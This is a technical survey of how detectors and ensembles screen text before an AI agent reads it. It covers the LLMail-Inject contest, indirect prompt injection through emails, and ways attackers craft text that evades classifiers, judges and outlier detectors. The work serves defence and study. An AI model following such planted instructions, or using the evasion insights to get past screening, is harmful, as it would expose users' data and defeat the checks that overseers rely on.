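# Ensemble Detectors That Screen Requests and Content Before They Reach an AI Agent

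## How a screen in front of an AI agent works

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An AI agent connects such a model to other software. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, call a system an agent when its language model takes in instructions and outside data, plans over several steps, calls tools such as an email program or a code interpreter, and updates its memory with the results. These abilities make agents useful, but they also make mistakes more harmful, because a misled agent may send the user's files to a stranger, while a misled chatbot only gives the user a bad answer.

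Many operators place a screen between the outside world and an agent's model. The screen inspects each text before the model reads it, then passes it, blocks it, or escalates it to a slower check. The screen contains one or more detectors, each of which gives the text a score or a verdict of benign or malicious. A screen that combines the outputs of several detectors into one decision is an ensemble. Screening is hard because malicious and benign texts are both written in ordinary language, often about the same subjects.

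### One task, from inbox to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox. The operator's software builds one long input from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the emails the agent has fetched. The model processes all of it and produces either a summary or a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that the software runs as a command.

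*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides an agent's input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, which anyone might have written. Both reach the model through the same channel, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

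In the inbox task, untrusted text can enter when the user types the request and again when the agent fetches the emails. A screen can check the request before the task starts, and each email as it arrives. Longer tasks have more entry points, since every web page, file and tool result adds new text. Some detectors run before the model and others alongside it, as *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) notes. Running a detector alongside the model shortens the wait, but the software must then hold back any tool call until the detector returns its result.

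The screen should look for different signs depending on who wrote the text. A malicious request is the user's own request for something harmful or forbidden, including a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get the model to break its rules. The signs are in the request itself, either a forbidden subject or a visible effort to get around a refusal.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone has planted it in content that the agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect kind and showed that an attacker with no access to a system can leave instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve them. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

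A planted instruction may ask for something harmless in itself. Sending a sales figure to a colleague is a normal request from a user, but it is an attack when the instruction comes from a stranger's email. A detector that looks for harmful subject matter will miss it. A better approach is to look for instructions where only information belongs, but this works less well on email because real emails usually contain instructions from one person to another. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, give this as the reason text classifiers performed poorly in their tests.

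Sources define "prompt injection" differently, which matters when comparing results. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and some accidental inputs as direct injections. A detector that does well on "prompt injection" may have been tested mostly on jailbreaks, in which case its score is little evidence of how well it detects instructions planted in emails.

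Abdelnabi and colleagues turned the inbox task into a public contest. Over two phases, 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it call its email tool without the user's consent. They knew in general how the defences worked, got feedback on every attempt, and faced no penalty for failing. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. About 180,000 reached the model unflagged. Of these, 7,200 made it call the tool, including 3,000 with the right address and content. Detectors flagged another 183,000, of which 34,000 would have triggered the tool.

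About 4% of the unflagged emails worked on the model, compared with about 19% of the flagged ones. Wording forceful enough to work on the model also tends to set off the detectors, so an attacker has to write a single text that influences the model without being flagged. The comparison is rough because the unflagged group includes harmless probes and submissions to contest levels that had no detector.

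### What the detectors look at

The oldest method, and the one that needs the least compute, is a rule-based detector. It searches the text for fixed phrases, suspicious formatting tags or signs of encoding, and takes well under a millisecond. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says rules are highly accurate on known attack vocabulary but miss paraphrases. But in *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a rule set on 450 texts that they had deliberately made hard, and it caught only 35% of the attacks while flagging 27% of the benign texts.

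An outlier detector learns from normal text only and flags whatever differs from it. A common score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference language model predicts the text. For a text of N words w₁ … w_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ given the words before it) ),

so strings of improbable words score high. (In practice the units are fragments of words.) *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) computes this score over stretches of the text, with the small model GPT-2 as the reference. The method suits attacks that look like gibberish. It has little to offer against an attack in fluent business English, and many of the contest emails read like ordinary work correspondence.

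Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of benign and malicious text. Most adapt a compact language model, such as DeBERTa (about 184 million parameters in its base version), to output the probability of an attack. They run in about ten milliseconds and handle paraphrase better than rules do. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that their typical error is to flag legitimate questions about attacks, such as those a security engineer might ask.

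Other classifiers work on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. TaskTracker, one of the contest's defences, records the activations before and after the model reads the emails and applies a simple linear classifier to the difference. A characteristic shift suggests that the emails have changed what the model is doing. Such a detector needs access to a model's activations, and that model has to process the text before the detector can check it. If it is the agent's own model, the agent has already read the text when the check runs, although it has not yet acted on it.

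A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to classify a text as an attack or benign. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a judge built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the most accurate single detector. It caught 88% of attacks and flagged 2% of benign texts, but took about 1.5 seconds per text, about ten thousand times as long as the rules. Judges are also harder for attackers to get past. Contest teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 506 failed submissions before their first success against the judge, compared with 89 against the text classifier.

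These families of detectors differ in what they learn. A detector that learns what normal text looks like needs no examples of attacks and may catch a new kind on its first appearance, provided the attack looks odd. But it will also flag harmless text that looks odd, such as a server log or a message in an unfamiliar language. A detector trained on attacks can catch one that reads fluently, provided its training data included something similar. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* likewise argues that an ensemble's performance depends on the underlying data, however many detectors it combines.

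Many systems sold as anomaly detection are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and their "anomaly" score measures resemblance to those attacks. Trained classifiers are the usual design among released detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates fifteen detectors, all of them trained classifiers, though its selection favoured them by starting from models listed for text classification. *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists the toolkit LLM Guard among rule-based tools, but the LLM Guard prompt-injection scanner tested in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) runs a trained DeBERTa classifier. Because such descriptions can be unreliable, it is more useful to ask a vendor what text the detector was trained on.

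### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the screen flags the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent text.

For example, a detector might flag 800 of the 1,000 malicious texts in a test set and 20 of the 1,000 benign ones. Four numbers describe the result.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
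|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | flagged malicious texts ÷ all malicious texts | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | flagged benign texts ÷ all benign texts | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Precision | flagged malicious texts ÷ all flagged texts | 800 ÷ 820 = 97.6% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 87.9% |

A detection rate is informative only alongside a false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* leaves out two released detectors because they flagged every passage of benign software documentation in its test. Even with a low false-positive rate, the chance of a false alarm grows with each text an agent reads. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, an agent that fetches twenty harmless texts has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

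Precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set as well as on the detector, and it drops steeply when attacks are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it has the same problem, and it also ignores how many benign texts the screen correctly let through. *Gate AI* (2026), in which developers test their own system on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, shows how little F1 can change when the rate of false alarms changes a lot. At the threshold that gave the best F1, 98.7%, the system flagged 4.2% of benign texts. When the developers capped that share at 1%, F1 fell only to 97.4%. An operator who receives thousands of innocent emails a day would care far more about the fourfold difference in false alarms than about 1.3 points of F1.

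Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by drawing the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. But the area averages over the whole curve, and a screen on a busy agent can only use the far left, where the false-positive rate is at most a few per cent. Two detectors with equal areas may perform very differently there.

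For this reason, a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is usually more informative. *Beyond Over-Refusal* sets the thresholds of its perplexity detectors on one collection of benign text, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, and measures the errors on a separate collection. If it used the same collection for both, the reported false-positive rate would partly reflect how well the thresholds fit that collection.

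Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate instead, a term with two meanings. Zhang and colleagues count every attack that the detectors miss. The contest counted an attack as successful only if it evaded the detectors and made the assistant call the tool with the right arguments. The two rates can be nearly equal or very different. When Zhang and colleagues fed their 255 attacks to a small agent with no screen, 252 led to the harmful action, so almost any attack the detectors missed would have succeeded. In the contest, the great majority of unflagged emails failed.

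### Ways of combining detectors

Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores that n detectors give a text x, and let vᵢ be 1 if sᵢ reaches detector i's threshold and 0 otherwise. The common rules are as follows.

| Rule | The screen flags the text when |
|---|---|
| Any detector flags | v₁ + … + vₙ ≥ 1 |
| Majority | v₁ + … + vₙ > n/2 |
| All must flag | v₁ + … + vₙ = n |
| Averaged score | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n ≥ t |
| Second model trained on the scores | g(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ t |
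| Routing | vᵣ = 1, where r is the detector chosen for x |
| Cascade (two stages) | s₁ ≥ a and s₂ ≥ t₂ |

The voting rules use only verdicts, so they can combine detectors whose scores aren't comparable. Averaging keeps more information, because a nearly certain detector counts for more than one that barely crosses its threshold. But it depends on the scores sharing a scale, and a 0.7 from one classifier may correspond to a very different risk than a 0.7 from another.

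A second model g deals with this by learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each score. It can also learn patterns, for instance that a high outlier score matters only when a rule has also matched. However, g adds another component that depends on training data, and if the examples do not resemble the traffic, the weights will be wrong.

Routing sends each text to a detector suited to it, perhaps one for web pages and another for code. This helps if different detectors are better at different kinds of input and the router identifies the kind correctly. If the router picks the wrong detector, the others don't run on that text and can't correct the mistake.

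A cascade mainly saves money and time. A fast, inexpensive detector checks every text, and only texts that score at or above a threshold, a, go on to a slower, more expensive one. The average time or money spent per text is c₁ + q·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts spent per text at each stage and q is the share of texts that go on. If a classifier takes 10 milliseconds, a judge takes 1.5 seconds and 5% of texts go on, the average is 85 milliseconds. Attacks that the first stage lets through never reach the judge, so the cascade cannot detect more attacks than its first stage does. Designers therefore choose a low threshold and use the second stage to remove the extra false alarms. Some cascades have two thresholds at the first stage, so that low-scoring texts pass, high-scoring texts are blocked, and only those in between go to the judge.

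The system that Zhang and colleagues propose, SCOUT, mixes several of these rules. For each text it looks up similar past examples and how each detector behaved on them. A small language model then estimates which of the seven cheap detectors will be right this time. Those detectors run and cast a weighted vote, and if the vote is too close the text goes to the judge, provided the estimate for the judge is favourable too. On the 450 hard texts the rules compared like this:

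| Rule | Attacks detected | Benign texts flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the cheap detectors | 74.9% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| GPT-4o judge on every text | 88.2% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Cascade without routing | 91.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| Routing and cascade (SCOUT) | 93.7% | 7.2% | 395 s |

Both systems that call the judge selectively caught more attacks than the judge alone, because the lightweight detectors catch some attacks that the judge misses. They also flagged more than three times as many benign texts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does. SCOUT caught about seven more of the 255 attacks than the plain cascade. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the router.

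### Why the gain depends on different errors

The case for ensembles usually starts from a calculation that assumes the detectors err independently. This must hold separately among malicious texts and among benign ones, so that one detector missing an attack, for example, doesn't change the chance that the others miss it. If three detectors each have an 80% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, the chance p that a single detector flags a text is 0.8 for a malicious text and 0.02 for a benign one.

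| Rule | Chance of a flag | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | p | 80% | 2% |
| Any detector flags | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 99.2% | 5.9% |
| Majority | p³ + 3p²(1 − p) | 89.6% | 0.12% |
| All must flag | p³ | 51.2% | 0.0008% |

The any-flag rule nearly eliminates missed attacks but almost triples the false alarms. Requiring all three detectors to flag does the reverse. A single detector could make roughly the same trade-offs by changing its threshold. The majority rule reduces both missed attacks and false alarms, which is why voting looks attractive in theory.

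If the three detectors always agree, every text gets either three flags or none, so "at least one", "more than half" and "all" pick out the same texts. Each rule then gives 80% and 2%, the same as a single detector. The whole gain in the table came from the assumption that the detectors make different errors.

Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. Suppose none of the three detectors can recognise a tenth of all attacks, and each independently catches eight in nine of the rest. Each detector still catches 80% of attacks overall, so testing them individually would not reveal the difference. But the any-flag rule now catches 89.9% of attacks rather than 99.2%, and adding a hundred more detectors that miss the same tenth would still leave it below 90%. Detectors can also have fewer misses in common than they would if their errors were independent. If no attack escaped more than one of the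 three, the majority rule would catch every attack.

In the contest data, a text classifier missed 39.6% of the 25,323 emails that had triggered the tool, and two versions of TaskTracker built on different models missed 23.9% and 11.9%. If the errors had been independent, 1.1% of the emails would have escaped all three, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report that 4.4% did. A good part of the overlap comes from the two versions of TaskTracker. Both missed the same 7.3% of emails, compared with the 2.8% expected if their errors were independent. This is unsurprising because they use the same method and learned from the same data.

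Overlap between the detectors' errors also reduces false alarms. On 1,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, the text classifier flagged none, the two TaskTracker versions flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and a language-model judge flagged 5.0%. If their errors were independent, the any-flag rule would have flagged 14.0% of the emails. It flagged 10.0%, which is still twice the judge's rate. On the attacks, adding the other three detectors to the judge raised detection from 99.4% to 99.8%. The two tests may have used different thresholds, so the figures may not describe a single setting of the screen. But they suggest that when one detector is much stronger than the rest, adding the others under an any-flag rule mostly adds false alarms.

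Majority voting can disappoint for similar reasons. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a majority vote of the seven lightweight detectors had a 74.9% detection rate and a 28.2% false positive rate. A DeBERTa classifier from the same pool had rates of 76.9% and 32.8% alone, so voting only slightly changed the trade-off between detection and false positives. Three of the seven detectors take the same numerical summary of the text as input and were trained on the same examples, so they probably share many errors, and several of the others are weak.

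Two detectors with different names may in fact be the same. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that two released detectors, PIGuard and Injec-Guard, returned identical scores on every input tested. NIST warns that detection systems built on language models may also fail together with the model they monitor. This is an obvious risk when a judge uses the same model as the agent. Attackers who adapt make matters worse because they can search for a single text that gets past every detector, and a test on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how often such a text exists.

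## Outlier detectors fitted only to normal prompts

A strict outlier detector uses no data from known attacks. Its developer fits it to normal prompts and sets its threshold from the scores of other normal prompts. This makes it a promising addition to an ensemble of trained classifiers, provided that attacks look unusual and harmless prompts look ordinary.

### Prediction trajectories

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, ran an early test of this idea on prompt injection. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model normally converts only the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. The tuned lens converts the earlier ones too. For each layer ℓ, the researchers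 trained a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ so that the prediction

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W_U

came as close as possible to the model's final one. Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the model's own matrix for turning a hidden state into a score for every word. The sequence of predictions from the first layer to the last is the prediction trajectory. The researchers expected an abnormal input to change this whole sequence.

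The researchers tested the idea on multiple-choice questions, which made it easy to turn a trajectory into a feature vector. They recorded the log probability of each answer option at each layer, then joined the numbers into one list. For some two-option tasks, they kept only the difference between the two log probabilities. The model, Pythia 12B, has 36 layers, so a four-option question yields about 144 numbers.

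The attack added the same message to each prompt, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. Nobody revised the message in response to the detectors. The researchers fitted two standard algorithms, isolation forest and local outlier factor, only to trajectories from normal prompts, then tested both on held-out prompts with and without the message.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures how quickly random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data.

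1. Draw a random sample of n normal feature vectors, usually 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, and cut the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values.
3. Repeat on each side of the cut until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, which is 8 for n = 256.
4. Build many such trees, typically 100, each from a fresh sample.

Suppose a feature has the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40 in a sample of five normal prompts. The first cut falls at random between 10 and 40, so there is a 90% chance that it separates the 40 from the others. A new prompt with a value of 38 will usually end up in the same short branch as the 40, while one with a value of 11.5 needs more cuts to isolate.

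To score a new prompt x, the software sends it down each tree and counts the cuts it passes, h(x). If x ends in a group that the depth limit left unsplit, the software adds an estimate of the cuts still needed. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n

where E[h(x)] is the average over all trees and c(n) is the average path length to expect in a random tree of n points. For n = 256, c is about 10.25. A prompt with a mean path of 5 scores 2^(−0.49) = 0.71, and one with a mean path of 12 scores 2^(−1.17) = 0.44. A path of exactly 10.25 gives 0.5, and higher scores are more anomalous.

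*A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) applies the algorithm to network traffic and gives the usual reasons for choosing it: it is lightweight, needs no labels, and copes better with attacks that are missing from the training data. But when the training data is all normal, every cut lies within the range of the normal sample, so a prompt slightly outside that range follows the same branches as one far outside it and gets the same score.

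### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF), published by Breunig and colleagues in 2000, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation for a new prompt x is as follows.

1. Find the k normal prompts nearest to x. The software library that Belrose and colleagues used has a default of k = 20.
2. For each neighbour, take the larger of two distances: the distance from x to the neighbour, and the distance from the neighbour to its own kth nearest neighbour. This keeps near-duplicates from producing enormous densities.
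3. Average these distances and take the inverse. This is the density around x.
4. Calculate the density around each neighbour in the same way.
5. Divide the neighbours' average density by the density around x.

An LOF near 1 means x is about as crowded as its neighbours. If the average distance in step 3 is 0.6, the density around x is 1.67. If the neighbours have an average density of 5, the LOF is 3, so x is a clear outlier.

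Because the comparison is local, the same distance can be normal in one place and suspicious in another. A shop's assistant might receive thousands of near-identical questions about deliveries and a few hundred rambling complaints. Two complaints may differ a lot without either being odd, but a delivery question that differs that much from the others is worth checking. Comparing points this way takes a lot of computation on large collections. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on images, gives the computation for n points as on the order of n² for LOF and n log n for isolation forest.

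### Results on nine tasks

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each detector, along with the model's accuracy before and after the attack.

| Task | Isolation forest | LOF | Baseline | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
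| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | F1 0.40 → 0.06 |
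| SciQ (science exams) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

Both algorithms ranked attacked prompts above normal ones almost without error on five tasks, but did much worse on the other four. Belrose and colleagues suggest that detection is nearly perfect when the attack pushes accuracy well below chance. That fits the first four rows but doesn't explain SST-2, where accuracy fell only to about chance, or MC TACO, where the attack eliminated nearly all correct answers but detection from the trajectories was still mediocre.

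The simpler baseline summarises the hidden states of normal prompts at the middle layer by their mean and spread, then measures how far a new prompt lies from the mean relative to that spread (a variant of the Mahalanobis distance). It did at least as well as the trajectory methods on every task except ARC-Challenge. The features mattered more than the algorithm. Decoding the layers with an older, untrained method reduced the area under the curve for LOF on BoolQ from 1.00 to 0.61.

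These conditions favored an outlier detector. The normal prompts in each test came from the same benchmark and had the same format as those used for fitting, so the attack was almost the only unusual thing about an attacked prompt. The messages in an inbox vary far more. An agent writing an email also has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities a detector could track.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a jailbreak detector that does not need answer options. MTK compares each new prompt with the stored hidden states of 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests. At each layer, it orders all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest of all 1,600 are benign, and 9.5 if four harmful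 requests are nearer than any benign prompt. An isolation forest fitted to benign prompts then scores the list of averages.

The developers report that MTK caught 95% of a set of machine-optimised jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. The forest learns only from benign prompts, but the ranks depend on known harmful requests, so MTK is only partly an outlier detector.

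### Perplexity as an outlier score

Perplexity needs no fitting once the reference model is trained. Its logarithm is the average negative log-likelihood of the text, so a screen can use either number and set the threshold from normal prompts.

Averaging over a long text can hide a short anomaly. For example, a 200-word email might contain 180 words with an average negative log-likelihood of 3.5 and 20 words of gibberish with an average of 9. The average for the whole email is 4.05, which may be unremarkable. The gibberish would stand out if it were scored separately.

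Scoring short stretches doesn't help if the attack reads naturally. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul calculated GPT-2 perplexities for benign prompts and prompt injections from the public SPML dataset, and found the two distributions nearly inseparable. They work for Trend Micro, a security vendor, and the article also promotes a trained classifier and the company's products. They plot the overlap but don't report error rates. They acknowledge that another reference model might give different distributions, and that the attacks in the dataset may lack variety.

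*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an academic test. It compared detectors on a cooking assistant whose instructions limited it to recipes, using attacks that tried to make it answer other questions. The perplexity detector's threshold was meant to flag at most 1% of benign queries, but it flagged 0.3% to 2.9%, depending on the model. It missed 24% to 100% of hand-written attacks and 0% to 51% of attacks that used machine-optimised strings, which tend to look like gibberish.

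The results also depended on the question inside the attack. Perplexity missed 24% to 78% of the hand-written attacks when the question came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 94% to 100% when it came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The averaging effect may explain this, since exam questions are often long and carefully worded, and an attack changes the average less when more fluent text surrounds it. Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

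### Embedding drift

Another approach is to compare a suspect text with a clean version of itself. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model (the encoder) computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If f(x) is the embedding of the clean text and f(x′) that of the suspect text, then

drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

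The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the drift is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The system classifies texts by setting a threshold on their drift scores. It first fits a Gaussian mixture, which models the scores as the sum of two bell curves, and treats the curve with the lower mean as the clean texts. The threshold starts where the two curves, weighted by their size, cross. If the fit fails or is unstable, the system instead uses a kernel density estimate, which smooths the scores into one curve, and looks for a valley between the peaks. A search then adjusts the threshold, with a 3% cap on false positives and a soft target of flagging half of all texts.

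The data came from the LLMail-Inject contest. Sekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each attack email to remove only the malicious part. They used about 86,000 pairs that matched an attack with its clean version, and as many pairs of two clean texts. The test set had 51,603 pairs, half of which included an attack.

The published false-positive rates don't agree with the published precision. When half the pairs contain attacks, the false-positive rate must equal recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The last column shows the rates calculated with this formula, which agree with the paper's accuracy figures.

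| Encoder | Detection rate | False-positive rate as published | False-positive rate from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The detector looks useful on either set of figures, but the test gives it a clean version of the content, which a deployed screen would usually lack. When an email arrives from a stranger, for example, the operator has no clean version of it. A language model could write one, as GPT-3.5 did here, but running a language model on every email removes much of the speed advantage. And if the rewriting worked reliably, the operator could give the agent the clean version and skip the detector. A clean version that wasn't generated exists only in narrow cases, such as a form letter or a web page that the agent also fetched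 the day before.

The clean versions in the study are questionable too. In four of the five sample pairs the paper prints, the "clean" email still asks the assistant to send the message the attacker wanted. GPT-3.5 mostly removed forceful wording and fake formatting. The drift score may therefore depend more on how much GPT-3.5 edited a text than on whether the text contains an injected instruction.

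Sekar and colleagues call the method "zero-shot", but they first trained each encoder on labelled pairs to push attacks away from their clean versions, so it also isn't strictly an outlier detector. Its target of flagging half the texts happens to match the share of attacks in the test set. If one email in a thousand were malicious, the Gaussian mixture would have hardly any second group to find, and the same target would flag hundreds of legitimate emails for each attack.

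### Putting scores on one scale

An isolation forest returns values between 0 and 1, LOF returns ratios around 1, and perplexity can run into the thousands. A plain average of the three would mostly reflect perplexity. Percentiles solve this without any examples of attacks. The operator runs every detector on N benign texts, and then replaces each new score with the share of benign texts that scored lower:

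uᵢ(x) = (number of benign texts whose score on detector i is below sᵢ(x)) / N

With 1,000 benign texts and invented scores, the conversion might look like this.

| Detector | Score of the new text | Benign texts below it | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.58 | 970 | 97.0 |
| LOF | 1.9 | 991 | 99.1 |
| Perplexity | 60 | 640 | 64.0 |

The average percentile is 86.7. All three numbers now measure how rare such a score is among harmless texts.

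A single detector that flags texts scoring above the 99th percentile of benign scores has a target false-positive rate of 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds this way. A combined score needs its own threshold, because three such detectors can together flag up to 3% of benign texts if any one flag is enough. The operator can return to 1% by computing the combined score on a separate set of benign texts and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.

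Averaging percentiles can miss an attack that only one detector flags. A text at percentiles 99.9, 50 and 50 averages 66.6, well below a text at 90 on all three, even though only one harmless text in a thousand would score that high on the first detector. Summing −ln(1 − uᵢ) instead, as in Fisher's method, gives 8.3 for the first text and 6.9 for the second. Counting the new text as one of the benign ones avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The operator again sets the threshold from benign traffic.

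A percentile threshold is reliable only if the benign texts used to set it resemble the prompts the detector will screen. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model.

### Harmless oddities and fluent attacks

An outlier score estimates how rare a text is among benign texts. The best possible decision depends on the ratio of how common the text is among attacks to how common it is among benign texts. A server log is rare among both. A polite email with a planted instruction may be fairly common among attacks and not especially rare among ordinary emails. The email would then have the higher ratio, but the log would have the higher outlier score.

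*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) provides evidence of the first kind of error, in detectors for models that read both images and text. It re-tests JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct benign inputs and flags inputs it reconstructs badly. JailDAM's precision was 95% in the original test. When the researchers added harmless inputs of kinds it had never seen, such as questions about medical images, precision fell to 57%, though it still caught 95% of attacks. The changed ratio of harmless inputs to attacks may explain part of that drop, but the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that ratio, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.71.

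With errors like these, an outlier detector's flag is a poor reason to block a text outright, but the detector could still send unusual texts to a slower check.

*AegisUI* (2026) reports the opposite error in an isolation forest applied to the structured data that AI agents send to build user interfaces. The forest missed attacks that changed only one or two button labels, because their measured features stayed within the normal range. Better features can help, as the tuned-lens results suggest, but only if the attack changes them. Attackers who know the features can also try to keep them looking normal. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of MTK and of the model, MTK's detection rate was 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on another model, Vicuna.

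The detectors proposed in a re-test of JailDAM use examples of attacks as well as benign inputs. They measure how much closer a new input lies to known attacks than to known benign inputs, which approximates the ratio. On a harder test with a model called LLaVA, one version caught 94% of attacks and flagged 10% of benign inputs, compared with 71% and 27% for the original JailDAM. However, the new detectors depend on attack examples. They missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation when their training included no examples of them, and adding five to ten examples improved detection dramatically.

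## BAGEL, nine small classifiers behind a router

A trained classifier works best on attacks that resemble its training data, so training several classifiers on different collections of attacks can widen coverage. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built this way, called BAGEL. It combines nine small classifiers, each trained on a different public dataset, with a router that predicts which one suits a given prompt. When a new kind of attack appears, the operator trains one more classifier on examples of it and leaves the others unchanged.

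In February 2026 the researchers reported an F1 of 0.922 on prompts from the same nine datasets. In an October 2026 revision of the paper, they tested BAGEL on datasets not used in its training, and the F1 was 0.757.

### The base model, Prompt Guard 2

All nine classifiers start as copies of Prompt Guard 2, a free detector from Meta. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines malicious text as text that explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. A blunt request for something dangerous doesn't fit that definition, and a politely worded instruction planted in an email may not either. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful.

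Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, which takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. An operator has to split longer texts into segments and scan each one, and each extra segment raises the chance of a false alarm.

Meta added a penalty to the model's training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The classifier computes a raw score for each label, f_b for benign and f_m for malicious. In the method that Meta adapted, the energy of a text x is

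E(x) = −ln(e^(f_b) + e^(f_m))

so a very high raw score for either label makes the energy strongly negative. Meta's penalty applies when a benign training prompt has strongly negative energy. This discourages the classifier from fitting too closely to the particular benign prompts it was trained on.

At a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private jailbreak benchmark, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%, although their areas under the ROC curve were close, at 0.987 and 0.998. No outside group has a copy of the benchmark, so the 97.5% figure rests on Meta's own report. Meta also tested the second model in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, where it stopped 81.2% of attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Meta adds that results depend on the application and that fine-tuning on an application's own prompts improves them.

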